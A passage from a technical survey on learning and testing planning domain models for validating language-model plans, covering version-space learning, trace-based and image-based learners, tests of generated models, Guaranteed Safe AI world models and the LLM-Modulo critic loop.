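- the *optimistic* lists O, the shortest ones that fit, which start with just the empty list

Every other list that fits lies between P and one of the lists in O. The algorithm updates both boundaries after each record, where s is the state before the action:

| Record | Pessimistic list P | Optimistic lists O |
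|---|---|---|
| Success in s | Remove every literal that is not in s | Discard any list containing a literal that is not in s |
| Failure in s | Discard P if all of it holds in s | Replace any list that holds in s with longer ones, each adding one literal that is in P but not in s |

The method also keeps two boundaries for effects. The sure effects start empty and gain the literals in s′ \ s after each success. The possible effects start with every literal and lose those that are not in s′. If a sure effect is missing from s′, or an observed change is not among the possible effects, no list of effects fits the traces. A failure has no next state, so it gives no evidence about effects.

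Suppose that the robot also tries take-milk once with the fridge shut and everything else in place, and fails. The preconditions then develop as follows:

| After | Pessimistic list | Optimistic lists | Lists that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | All ten literals | The empty list | 1,024 |
| Success, light on | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, not holding-milk, light-on | The empty list | 32 |
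| Success, light off | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, not holding-milk | The empty list | 16 |
| Failure, fridge shut | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, not holding-milk | fridge-open | 8 |

Before the failure, an empty list of preconditions was consistent with the traces. But an empty list would have allowed the failed attempt, so the list must include a literal that is on the pessimistic list and was false at the time. Only fridge-open meets both conditions, so it must be a precondition.

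The failure is this informative only because a single literal was missing. If the robot had also been holding a cup, the missing literal could have been fridge-open or hand-empty, and the algorithm would have kept two optimistic lists, one for each explanation. A random failed attempt usually violates several preconditions at once, so a deliberate test that changes one thing at a time is more informative.

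Aineto and Scala prove that the pessimistic boundaries give a sound model, and that any model that allows more can't be guaranteed sound on the same evidence. The optimistic boundaries give a complete model, and any model that allows less can't be guaranteed complete. When the two boundaries meet, the algorithm has found the true model.

Tests on four competition domains scored each model on how well it separated successful from failed actions. The domains were given extra action parameters to make learning harder. The complete model generally did better with few records, and the sound model overtook it as the number of records grew. The sound model was stronger in Blocksworld, where failures greatly outnumbered successes, and the complete model was stronger in the elevator and satellite domains, where successes and failures were more balanced.

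### Three verdicts instead of two

Aineto and Scala do not describe a validator, but their theorems make a third answer possible besides yes and no. For a single action in a state s:

- The action is *surely applicable* if s contains the whole pessimistic list.
- It is *surely inapplicable* if s does not contain all of any optimistic list.
- Otherwise it is *undecided*.

After the two successes and the failure, take-milk gets these verdicts:

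| Situation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At the fridge, door open, hand empty | Surely applicable | All eight lists allow it |
| At the fridge, door shut, hand empty | Surely inapplicable | All eight lists require fridge-open |
| At the fridge, door open, a cup in the hand | Undecided | Four lists require hand-empty and four do not |

In the true kitchen, the robot cannot take the milk while its hand is full. An ordinary validator using the pessimistic model would correctly reject the attempt, but it would also reject a harmless departure from the traces. The verdict "undecided" distinguishes actions that the evidence does not cover from those it rules out.

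It also shows what to test next. If the robot tries to take the milk while holding the cup and fails, hand-empty joins the optimistic list, which settles the question. Aineto and Scala suggest that concentrating on this region between the boundaries should speed up learning. Such a test may be reasonable in a simulator, but not with a drug-delivery robot.

### Verdicts on whole plans

The validator can decide whether to accept a plan of several steps by stepping through it in the pessimistic model alone. If the plan is valid there, it is also valid in the true model. The test accepts every plan that is valid in all the models that fit the traces, because the pessimistic model is one of them.

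Rejection is harder because the effects may be uncertain too. Both successful uses of take-milk began and ended with the robot at the fridge. If the robot could somehow take the milk from across the room, which the optimistic list allows, it might or might not end up at the fridge. The validator therefore has to keep a set of possible states:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. For the next action, drop every state in which it is surely inapplicable.
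3. For each remaining state, apply every combination of effects that fits the traces, and collect all the results.
4. Repeat for each action. Reject the plan if no states are left, or if none of the final states satisfies the goal.

If the pessimistic model does not accept the plan and this procedure does not reject it, the verdict is undecided.

Take a robot that starts on the far side of the kitchen with an empty hand, the fridge already open, and the one-step plan "take-milk". The action is undecided, and there are two possible results, one with the robot at the fridge and one without:

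| Goal | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|
| Hold the milk | Undecided, because the action may not be applicable |
| Hold the milk at the fridge | Undecided, and only one of the two results satisfies the goal |
| Hold the milk with the fridge shut | Rejected, because the fridge is open in both results |

Once a plan contains an undecided step, the validator cannot accept it but may still be able to reject it. The set of possible states can grow quickly, because an action with k uncertain effects can produce up to 2^k states from each current state, and the next action may split each of those again.

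The procedure also leaves some plans undecided that it could in principle reject. Suppose it is unclear whether go-to-fridge turns on the light, and a plan uses this action twice. The optimistic model allows either outcome at each use, so the light may come on the first time and stay off the second, even in otherwise identical circumstances. This cannot happen in a deterministic model. A plan that can succeed only in this way therefore fails in every model that fits the traces, but it can still succeed in the optimistic model. A more exact validator would have to check the plan in each of those models separately.

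The three answers are a coarse version of the robustness score that Nguyen and colleagues calculate. Acceptance means the plan works in every possible model, and rejection means it works in none. Unlike in their method, the traces determine which parts of the model are uncertain, so nobody has to mark those parts by hand or assign them weights.

Uncertainty about facts needs separate treatment. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a plan only if each precondition is a known fact or follows from known facts. This guards against a robot assuming that the fridge door is open, but the verifier does not check the rule that the door must be open.

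### Errors in the records

All these guarantees fail if the records are wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor reports the fridge as shut throughout one successful use of take-milk. A learner trained only on successes will remove fridge-open from the preconditions, because the action appears to have worked with the door shut. Nothing signals the error, and the resulting model accepts a plan that takes milk from a shut fridge, which a validator should reject.

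With the earlier failure on record, the same sensor error can be detected. The failure established that fridge-open is required, and the false record contradicts this, so no list of preconditions fits all the data. Aineto and Scala call this a *collapse* of the version space. A collapse means either that the records contain errors or that the true rules cannot be expressed in the given form. For instance, take-milk might fail even when all four literals hold, because the carton has frozen to the shelf. The collapse would then show that the vocabulary lacks a fact. But an error causes a collapse only if it contradicts other records, so the absence of a collapse does not show that the data are clean.

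Juba and colleagues believe that safe learning can be extended to random errors if every fact has the same error rate or if the individual rates are known. The model would then be safe only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and vary between facts, and the environment is also partly random, they think safe learning is impossible. The learner could not tell a true precondition that the sensor sometimes misreads from a fact that merely tends to be true at the same time.

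### When part of the state is hidden

A trace may also be correct but incomplete. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) presents SLAF, an early algorithm for this case. SLAF maintains a logical formula that describes every combination of action rules and current state that fits the observations so far. This preserves uncertainty much as a version space does, but Aineto and Scala note that the formula is less compact and that extracting a concrete model from it takes a separate solver.

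In *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) study when a learner can recover hidden information completely, using the sliding puzzle as an example. A standard domain model describes a move with three parameters: the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. A person watching might record only "up". Their algorithm, SYNTH, looks for descriptions that pick out exactly one object in every state where the action occurred. It finds the blank cell, then the cell above the blank, then the tile in that cell, and these three objects supply the missing parameters. If the traces don't mention the blank either, SYNTH can identify it as the only cell without a tile.

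Jansen and colleagues prove that the learned model is equivalent to the hidden one, given a suitable finite set of traces and provided that the algorithm can identify the hidden objects one at a time. In their experiments on a range of standard domains, the learned models agreed with the true ones in every check. Learning took between a few seconds and 28 minutes.

The perfect score depends on the researchers having chosen traces long enough, and tasks large enough, for SYNTH to find the correct model. In one version of the puzzle, boards smaller than 5 by 5 led it to descriptions that were not valid in general. A user without the true model would have no direct way to notice this. A guarantee that holds only once the traces are rich enough is therefore weaker for validation than one that holds after every trace.

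A follow-up by Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, identifies how much a learner has to see. In a delivery domain, an agent moves around a grid and carries packages:

| What the traces record about actions | What they must also record about states |
|---|---|
| Destination of each move, and which package the agent picks up | Nothing |
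| Direction of each move, and which package the agent picks up | The agent's position and the layout of the grid |
| Direction of each move, and only that a pick-up occurred | The agent's position, the layout, and any package in the agent's own cell (at most one per cell) |

More information about the state can make up for less informative action records. These results assume that each type of fact is missing in a regular way, for example because the traces never record it, so they do not cover a sensor that fails now and then.

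### Learning from images

Camera images add another difficulty, because the learner has to work out which facts hold in each one. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, by Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026), presents NeSyAM, a system that learns from images in which some objects are hidden. Each trace contains the images, the actions, and a full symbolic description of the final state. If the gripper is out of view in the image taken after the robot picks up a block, that image cannot show whether the robot is holding the block, but later images or the final state may.

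NeSyAM generates complete sequences of states that obey its current action rules. It compares each sequence with all the images and the final state, then adjusts the rules. ROSAME-I, the earlier system it builds on, interprets each image separately and then checks whether neighbouring interpretations agree. An obscured image can therefore cause errors more easily in ROSAME-I than in NeSyAM.

Kikaj and colleagues tested both systems on six visual domains. For every pair of an action and a fact, the system had to decide whether the fact was a precondition that stays true, an add effect, a delete effect, or not involved at all. Of the 191 pairs, 90 were real preconditions or effects and 101 were not involved. The table gives the average number of correct answers over three runs:

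| Images | NeSyAM, real (of 90) | ROSAME-I, real (of 90) | NeSyAM, not involved (of 101) | ROSAME-I, not involved (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 90 | 87 | 28 | 96 |
| Random parts hidden | 88 | 61 | 36 | 46 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | 89 | 68 | 24 | 59 |

NeSyAM found nearly all the real preconditions and effects even with parts of the images hidden, but it also labelled most of the uninvolved facts as preconditions or effects. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this to the same limit that affects take-milk. If a fact holds before and after every success, the traces cannot show whether the action required it. Stern and Juba's method is safe because it deliberately keeps all such facts as preconditions, but NeSyAM has no such guarantee. Its invented preconditions would make a validator reject valid plans, and its invented effects could make a validator wrongly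 reject or wrongly accept a plan.

### Combining traces with documentation

Text and traces tend to have different gaps, so it makes sense to use both. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses both for software tools that language-model agents call, such as a calendar or an email service. A tool's description usually specifies how to call it but not what must be true beforehand or what changes afterwards. In Contract2Tool, a language model writes a *contract* for each tool, listing its preconditions, effects and a risk label. A program then converts the terms into a fixed vocabulary and rejects malformed entries.

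Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 synthetic tools with known contracts, giving the language models different kinds of evidence. The first two columns of results are F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and all the figures are averages over several language models:

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name, description and input/output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
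| The same, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

Documentation gave the language models nearly perfect preconditions but did not improve the effects. One reason is that documentation describes what a person would see. For instance, a calendar search "returns a list of events", but the next tool needs the identifier of a particular event. A trace shows that the identifier is available after the search. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts were entirely correct.

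Babu and Iyer use the contracts to decide which tools an agent can see at each step, instead of checking a finished plan. A missing effect can then hide a tool the agent needs, much as it would make a validator reject a valid plan. Over 283 steps, contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation alone made the correct next tool visible 84% of the time. Contracts it wrote from traces, with or without documentation, did so 100% of the time.

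They then ran five language models as agents on 102 tasks. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, failed nearly every task even with the true contracts, apparently because of a problem with its tool calls, so Babu and Iyer reported it separately. The averages for the other four were:

| Tools visible to the agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Chosen with the true contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
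| Chosen with the learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The learned contracts were almost as useful as the true ones, even though nearly a quarter of them were not exactly right. But the filter showed the agents only one tool at a time, so they had little to decide. The high success rates were mostly due to the contracts and the filter.

The setting was also favourable to learning from traces. Most of the traces came from correct runs in the same benchmark, so they probably showed exactly the changes that the benchmark's tasks rely on. The tools were simulations with a vocabulary fixed in advance. Real logs would contain failed calls, permission errors and rarely used functions. Because the traces were mostly successes, the preconditions had to come mainly from the text. Contract2Tool can use failed calls as evidence of missing preconditions, but Babu and Iyer's experiments hardly tested this.

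## Testing a generated model before relying on its verdicts

A safe learner guarantees a sound model if its assumptions about the traces hold. A domain model written by a language model has no such guarantee, so it must be tested before anyone trusts a validator that uses it. Some tests need only the model file, while others need a planner, plans known to work, a working environment or a reference model. The tests also differ in which mistakes they can reveal.

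Parsing is the weakest test. A parser finds missing brackets, undeclared types and undefined predicates, but it cannot check whether the model describes a kitchen correctly. All four of the faulty kitchen models described earlier would parse.

### Solvable test problems

A stronger test is to see whether a planner can solve problems in the model. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, used this test while extracting domain models from 12,393 videos of robot arms handling objects. A model that accepts both images and text proposes actions from key frames of each video, and a language model revises them. The draft then has to pass two checks:

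1. A language model writes five test problems of increasing difficulty. A planner must solve at least 60% of them, or three out of five.
2. Another language model reads the plan for the hardest solvable problem and looks for steps that make no physical sense, such as stacking an object on itself.

The system revises a draft that fails and discards it after five unsuccessful rounds. The language model that writes the test problems receives the predicates but not the actions, so it cannot adapt the problems to faulty actions. It can still make the same mistake about the domain as the model that proposed the actions, and the test problems cannot include facts that the predicates cannot express.

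Like the planner feedback in LLM-DMGR, a solvability check mainly finds models that are too strict. Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, deleted random terms from the preconditions and effects in 15 correct domains. A planner failed to find a plan 14% of the time with one term missing and about 30% of the time with three missing. They present this as evidence that small mistakes can make planning impossible, but for someone testing a model, the 86% of one-term cases where the planner still found a plan are more worrying, because a solvability check would have missed the error.

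UniDomain also shows that a model can pass syntax and solvability checks and still be of little use. When Ye and colleagues planned each task with the model from the single most relevant video, every model passed both checks, but only 19% of the real tasks succeeded. Merging the models from 40 videos raised the success rate to 85%. The single-video models probably failed because each covered too few actions, not because their rules were wrong.

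The second check in UniDomain can catch domain models that are too permissive, since a language model may flag a plan that takes milk from a shut fridge. But such judgements are unreliable, as the audit by Rosa and colleagues showed for problem files. They can also reject correct files. In three of that study's domains, 18% of the final files matched the reference but failed at least one of the pipeline's checks, which included a language-model critic.

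### Plans that work and steps that no plan can skip

A correct model must accept any plan that has already worked in the real environment. Replaying such plans takes little compute, and a rejection shows that the domain model or the problem file contains a mistake. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the model is correct, since a model with correct effects and no preconditions would accept the same plans.

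To catch a model that is too permissive, a tester needs evidence about what should fail, such as plans known to be invalid, or *landmarks*. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (James Oswald and colleagues) uses both landmarks and working plans, and defines a landmark as a set of actions, at least one of which must occur in every valid plan for a task. For the milk task, {open-fridge} is a landmark.

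The system has a language model write a domain model and then generates two kinds of feedback:

- **Plan feedback.** VAL replays working plans in the generated model. If it rejects one, the language model receives a message about the inapplicable action or the unmet goal.
- **Landmark feedback.** A planner finds plans in the generated model. If they skip a landmark, the message names the actions of which at least one must appear.

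In the kitchen example, a model that omits the precondition fridge-open from take-milk still passes the replay of "go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk". But a planner using this model finds "go-to-fridge, take-milk", and the landmark check reveals the mistake because this plan skips open-fridge.

### Random actions in both directions

Mahdavi and colleagues test a model without using any known plans. They take random sequences of actions that work in the environment and try them in the generated model, then do the reverse. A sequence that works only in the environment shows the model is too strict, and one that works only in the model shows the model is too permissive. The test needs a list of objects, the names and parameters of the actions, and an environment that reports whether an action succeeded.

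Let a be the share of the environment's sequences that the model can execute, and b the share of the model's sequences that the environment can execute, each averaged over lengths from one to ten steps. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A harmonic mean stays low if either share is low. A model that permits everything has a = 1, and if only a tenth of its sequences work in the environment, b = 0.1. The score is then 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

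The four faulty kitchen models show how these tests differ. Suppose the task is to get the milk, with the light on throughout:

| Test | take-milk lacks fridge-open | take-milk also needs light-on | take-milk leaves hand-empty true | open-fridge does not add fridge-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Solvability | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Replaying the correct plan | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
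| Landmarks | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Enough random sequences, both ways | Found | Missed | Found | Found |

Random action sequences quickly expose the missing fridge-open precondition. After go-to-fridge, the faulty model allows three actions, including taking the milk from the shut fridge, so a third of its two-step sequences reveal the mistake. No test finds the invented light-on precondition, because every test starts with the light on and no action turns it off, so the tester would have to start some tests with it off.

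Mahdavi and colleagues also used the score to guide GPT-4 as it wrote and revised files for ten domains. In the best of four runs for each domain, their system solved 66% of tasks with an average score of 0.84. When it worked on only one candidate at a time, it solved 34% with a score of 0.53. But the score did not always match the share of tasks solved. In Barman and in the sandwich domain Childsnack, the system achieved a perfect score but solved no tasks. In the Movie domain, the one-candidate version solved every task with a score of 0.07.

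Mahdavi and colleagues observed that domain models with perfect scores were very close to the originals, so faulty problem files may explain the unsolved tasks. Another possible reason is that ten random steps rarely reach the later stages of mixing a cocktail. The test also requires an environment where failed actions do no harm, which usually means a simulator.

### The rule that random tests miss

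*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures what happens when a rule matters in practice but rarely comes up in random tests. The models are Python programs for games, but they serve a similar purpose to PDDL files. Each one lists the legal moves in a state and computes the next state.

The main experiment uses a chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players, because most of those games ended earlier, but about half of the games in which a search program, used as the competent player, played itself.

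GPT-5.4-mini received a description of the game without the added rule, along with records of about 40 random games. It wrote a model and could revise it up to five times. A model passed if it predicted every recorded transition correctly (100% transition accuracy).

Nine of 20 models passed, all in cases where the recorded games happened not to include one decided by the rule. The test worked in the ten cases where the records did include such a game, and all ten models failed. The remaining model failed because it got the basic game wrong.

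A search program then used different models to play against the same program with the true rules. Draws count as half a win:

| Model used by the player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| True rules (the baseline) | 0.495 |
| Hand-written model that omits only the added rule | 0.404 |
| Language-model-written models that omit the rule and passed the test | 0.345 |
| Language-model-written models from complete rules | 0.471 |

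With the hand-written model, the missing rule alone lowered performance by 0.091. The language model's own programs did worse, probably because they also contained other small mistakes. Measuring accuracy in the states the search program visited would not have given much warning either. A model without the rule was still right in at least 98% of those states, because the rule affected fewer than 1% of them.

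The chance of missing a rule is easy to calculate. Let r be the probability that one random run triggers it. A single run misses the rule with probability 1 − r. If the runs are independent, the probability that all N of them miss it is the product of N such factors:

P(all miss) = (1 − r)^N

For the rule in the game, r is 2.5%:

| Random runs | Chance that all of them miss the rule |
|---|---|
| 20 | 60% |
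| 40 | 36% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

For a rule that comes up once in a thousand runs, the chance is still 37% after 1,000 runs.

The same calculation, reversed, gives an upper limit on how often undetected errors occur. If a generated model passes N new runs without a mismatch, a tester can be 95% confident that the model's mistakes would show up in fewer than about 3/N of such runs, or about 3% for 100 runs. The runs have to be new because the language model may have fitted its program to the ones it was given.

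### What carries over to plan checking

The formula also applies to planning domain models, where r is the chance that a test run reaches a situation in which the faulty rule makes a difference. For the invented light-on precondition, r is zero in kitchen tests that keep the light on. A thousand near-copies of one task also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent runs.

The measured loss of 0.091 can't be applied to a plan validator, because it depends on the game, the opponent and how far ahead the program searches. A missing rule affects a validator only when someone submits a plan that breaks that rule. Suppose 10% of a language model's plans break a rule with an r of 2.5% and no other rule. If the generated model lacks that rule, there is a 36% chance that 40 test runs will not reveal the gap. The validator would then accept all of those plans that otherwise reach the goal.

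Rules that matter in competent play but rarely come up in random play may be uncommon. Aguilar Martín tried several extra rules in Connect Four, and every one that strongly influenced competent play also decided at least 12% of random games. Forty random games would almost certainly reveal such a rule. In small games with complete written rules, the models that passed the random test were also right in the states that competent players reached. Random testing is most likely to miss an error when competent behaviour leads to situations that random behaviour seldom reaches. This may well happen with long plans, since a robot acting at random is unlikely to get far into a 50-step task.

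### Better tests and fuller rules

One remedy is to test the model on the states that the planner reaches. When Aguilar Martín checked the faulty model on games between competent players, its accuracy fell to 99.96%, which was enough to fail a test that requires 100%. In Beacon, a game in which players have to infer hidden information, a deliberately faulty model passed 2,000 random games without a mismatch and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with a game played by a trusted reference planner revealed the fault. For a plan validator, the natural equivalent is to run a sample of the language model's own plans in a simulator, including plans that the validator accepted.

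Tests that exposed a missing rule did not help the language model add it. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and its smaller version 54 real examples of the rule being applied, and neither inferred it. In a larger test, with up to 200 games in the first batch and new ones at each revision, all 120 generated models still lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then corrected the test software's error messages, which had not shown the expected results and so might have caused the failure, but all 12 new models also lacked the rule. In most of these cases, the language model fixed everything except the transitions that depended on the rule.

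When the description included the rule, the smaller model wrote it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín therefore recommends completing the written rules instead of adding examples. The evidence comes from one game and two sizes of a model that OpenAI has since surpassed. Aguilar Martín only conjectures that all language models behave this way.

The result also doesn't apply to the learning algorithms in the previous section, which inferred from two successes and one failure that take-milk requires fridge-open. Those algorithms choose from lists of known facts, whereas the language model had to generate the idea of counting pieces at the move limit.

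### Comparison with a reference model

If a correct model already exists, a tester can compare the two directly. Oswald and colleagues use a measure called *heuristic domain equivalence*, or HDE. For each test problem, a planner finds a set of plans P in the reference model and a set P′ in the generated model. VAL then checks each set in the other model:

HDE = ½ × (share of P valid in the generated model + share of P′ valid in the reference model)

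The final score is the average over all test problems. A low first share means the generated model is too strict, and a low second share means it is too permissive. If the planner finds no plan in the generated model, the second share counts as zero.

If the planner supplies only the shortest plan from each model, the kitchen model that omits fridge-open from take-milk has an HDE of 50%. The reference plan, "go-to-fridge, open-fridge, take-milk", is valid in both models, but the generated model's plan, "go-to-fridge, take-milk", is invalid in the reference model, so HDE is ½ × (1 + 0). Because HDE is an ordinary average, a model that permits everything can also score 50%. Mahdavi and colleagues avoid this inflation by using a harmonic mean. A middling HDE is therefore hard to interpret without the two shares it averages.

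Oswald and colleagues used HDE to evaluate their feedback system on eight domains, some of them new. They ran each language model 20 times per domain, or 160 times for each kind of feedback. The table gives the average HDE, with the number of perfect scores in brackets:

| Feedback | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (13) | 46% (30) | 54% (17) |
| Landmarks | 48% (22) | 61% (42) | 71% (35) |
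| Plans | 47% (15) | 58% (44) | 64% (31) |
| Both | 45% (11) | 61% (37) | 67% (32) |
| Both, with search | 48% (18) | 66% (43) | 71% (34) |

The system picks one feedback message at random in every row except the last, where it tries several and continues from the most promising result. Feedback clearly helped the two GPT models and made little difference to DeepSeek. Landmarks worked about as well as whole plans, which is useful because a person can say "you have to open the fridge" without writing a plan. Combining landmarks and plans was not always better than using one of them.

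With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5-mini produced at least one perfect model in every domain. But about four in five of its models with this setup were imperfect, even after up to 15 rounds of feedback each. Without a reference model, a user would not know which of the 20 attempts were perfect.

The feedback also depends on a reference model. Oswald and colleagues generated the working plans and the landmarks from the true domain, but did not show that domain to the language model. In a new domain, the plans would have to come from execution logs or an expert, and the landmarks from someone who knows which steps are unavoidable. These plans and landmarks might contain mistakes or cover only the usual cases.

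Two models can have a perfect HDE and still not be equivalent. HDE is calculated from five evaluation problems with up to 100 plans each, so it could miss a difference in a rule that none of those plans uses.

For small domains, a program can instead compare the generated model with a reference model in every reachable state. Aguilar Martín did this for a generated model of tic-tac-toe, checking 5,478 states and 16,167 transitions, and found no error that could affect play. The kitchen has only four states reachable from its usual starting point. Such a comparison is conclusive for the starting points it covers, but the number of states can be large. Another game in the same study has more than three million reachable states on a small board. Anyone who already has a complete reference model can also use it for validation, so this test is mostly useful for evaluating the method that generated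 the model.

### Human review

A person reading the model can find mistakes that no test run has triggered. Aguilar Martín decided whether a program had learned the extra rule by looking for it in the code. Anyone who knew the rule could quickly see that it was missing, while 40 random games would fail to reveal the omission more than a third of the time. A reader may also notice gaps in the vocabulary, such as a kitchen model that cannot represent a door being shut, even though every test written in that vocabulary passes.

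To catch a missing rule, a reviewer has to know the rule and notice that it is absent, which is harder than spotting a wrong line. It probably helps to list each action's requirements before opening the file, then compare that list with the requirements in the file. A reviewer can also concentrate on the actions where accepting an invalid plan would do the most damage.

### Deciding whether the plan or the model is wrong

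When the validator and the environment give different results, or the validator rejects a plan that looks sensible, mismatched names are worth ruling out first. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a user who calls a robot Jarvis when its only name in the environment is robot1.

If a simulator is available, the tester can run the plan in it and compare the simulator's state just before the disputed action with the state the model predicts at that point.

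| Model's verdict on the action | Result in the simulator | States before the action | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Fails | Same | The plan |
| Not applicable | Succeeds | Same | The model has an extra precondition |
| Not applicable | Succeeds | Different | A wrong effect earlier in the plan, or a wrong initial state |
| Applicable | Fails | Same | The model lacks a precondition, or the vocabulary lacks a fact |
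| Applicable | Fails | Different | A wrong effect earlier in the plan, or a wrong initial state |

For example, if open-fridge does not add fridge-open, the validator reports the failure at take-milk, but comparing the states shows that they diverge right after open-fridge, so open-fridge is the action to correct. If every action succeeds and only the validator reports an unmet goal, either an effect is wrong or the problem file has the wrong goal.

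When plan feedback in Oswald and colleagues' system reports an inapplicable action, the cause could be a wrong precondition or a missing effect of an earlier action, and the language model has to determine which. Mahdavi and colleagues make this easier by sending the action sequence up to the failure and a description of the environment's state at that point. Feedback is least helpful when the planner finds no plan, because that failure does not point to any particular action.

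Without a simulator, a plan known to have worked can still be used to test the model. If the validator rejects it, the error must be in the model or the problem file. When the validator rejects an untested plan, its message narrows the dispute to a specific question, such as whether the fridge has to be open. Someone may be able to answer that by asking an expert or checking a manual, without reading any PDDL. If nearly all of the planner's past plans were valid, a rejection is also a reason to suspect the model.

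### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

Testing a world model is also a central problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which argues that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. The proposed design has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A plan validator has the same structure on a small scale, with the domain model as the world model, the goal as the specification, and VAL as the verifier.

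The proposal ranks world models by how much assurance they would provide. At the bottom, there is no explicit model, or only a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Causal models audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws are near the top. A PDDL file from a language model can at least be inspected, but it would count as audited only after experts had checked all of it, however many automatic tests it had passed. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

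A common objection is that nobody can build a good enough model of the real world. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the model need not be exact. It can set an upper limit of 50 on a temperature without predicting its value, and a guarantee based on that limit holds as long as the limit is right. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could really happen and possibly more. "Sound" has a different meaning here than in earlier sections, but the benefit is the same. A plan that succeeds under every outcome the model allows will also succeed in the world, provided the real outcome is among them.

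Critics who commented on the reply doubt that anyone can build such a model without making it too cautious to be useful. One, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, thinks the approach suits well-understood, closed domains. Another asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology.

The objection is weaker for a warehouse or a set of software tools, where engineers can list the possible outcomes of each action. Even there, the model would omit any outcome that nobody thought of. Ammann therefore also recommends monitoring the system while it runs, and switching to a trusted backup if observations stop matching the model. For the kitchen robot, this would mean that after open-fridge, it checks that the door has opened before reaching for the milk.

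## What happened when generated models checked language-model plans

Many papers propose checking a language model's plans against a generated model, but few have measured how well this works. In several of the best-known results, the researchers wrote the checker by hand, took it from the benchmark or had experts correct it first. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know where the checker came from, whether people corrected it and what scored the final plans.

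### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the basic arrangement its usual name, LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. A language model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. If necessary, the language model also converts the plan into a format that the checkers can read.
3. A set of checkers, called critics, examines the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as preconditions, timing and resources. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and may be language models themselves.
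4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller program combines the complaints into one message and the language model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

The message can be a bare "try again", one error or a full list of errors. For tasks in PDDL, the hard critic can be VAL, using a domain model that a language model helped to write. Experts correct the domain model once per domain, and users clarify their request once per task. Nobody repeatedly prompts the language model by hand, which Kambhampati and colleagues think would take too much time. They also worry about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Similarly, a person who keeps asking for another attempt until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer.

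Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans on their own, and that the loop is sound because its hard critics are sound. They describe a plan that VAL has accepted as "guaranteed correct by its model". The guarantee fails if a critic contains a mistake or if some requirement has no critic.

Even perfect critics can't ensure that the loop finds a plan, because the language model still has to propose a correct one. When VAL checked plans against the benchmarks' own domain models instead of generated ones, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in the version of Blocksworld with obscure names.

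### GPT-4 and a corrected model

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (May 2023), Guan and colleagues ran this kind of loop with domain models that GPT-4 had written one action at a time and experts had then corrected. GPT-4 also wrote the plans, using two worked examples and an English description of every action, translated from the corrected model. When a plan failed the check, GPT-4 received VAL's error messages in English, up to eight times per task.

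| Method | Household (27 tasks) | Logistics (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner, with the same model | 95% | 100% |

Guan and colleagues describe no separate simulator, so these figures measure whether plans worked in the corrected model. The experts' review is the evidence that the model itself was right. Fast Downward's few failures came from goals that GPT-4 had mistranslated.

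Feedback more than tripled the success rate in the household domain, but over half the tasks still failed. GPT-4 often repeated the same plan, or fixed one error and introduced another. Newer models would probably do much better, so the GPT-4 figures are mainly of historical interest. However, the gap between the second and third rows raises a question that is still open.

### Why not plan with the model directly?

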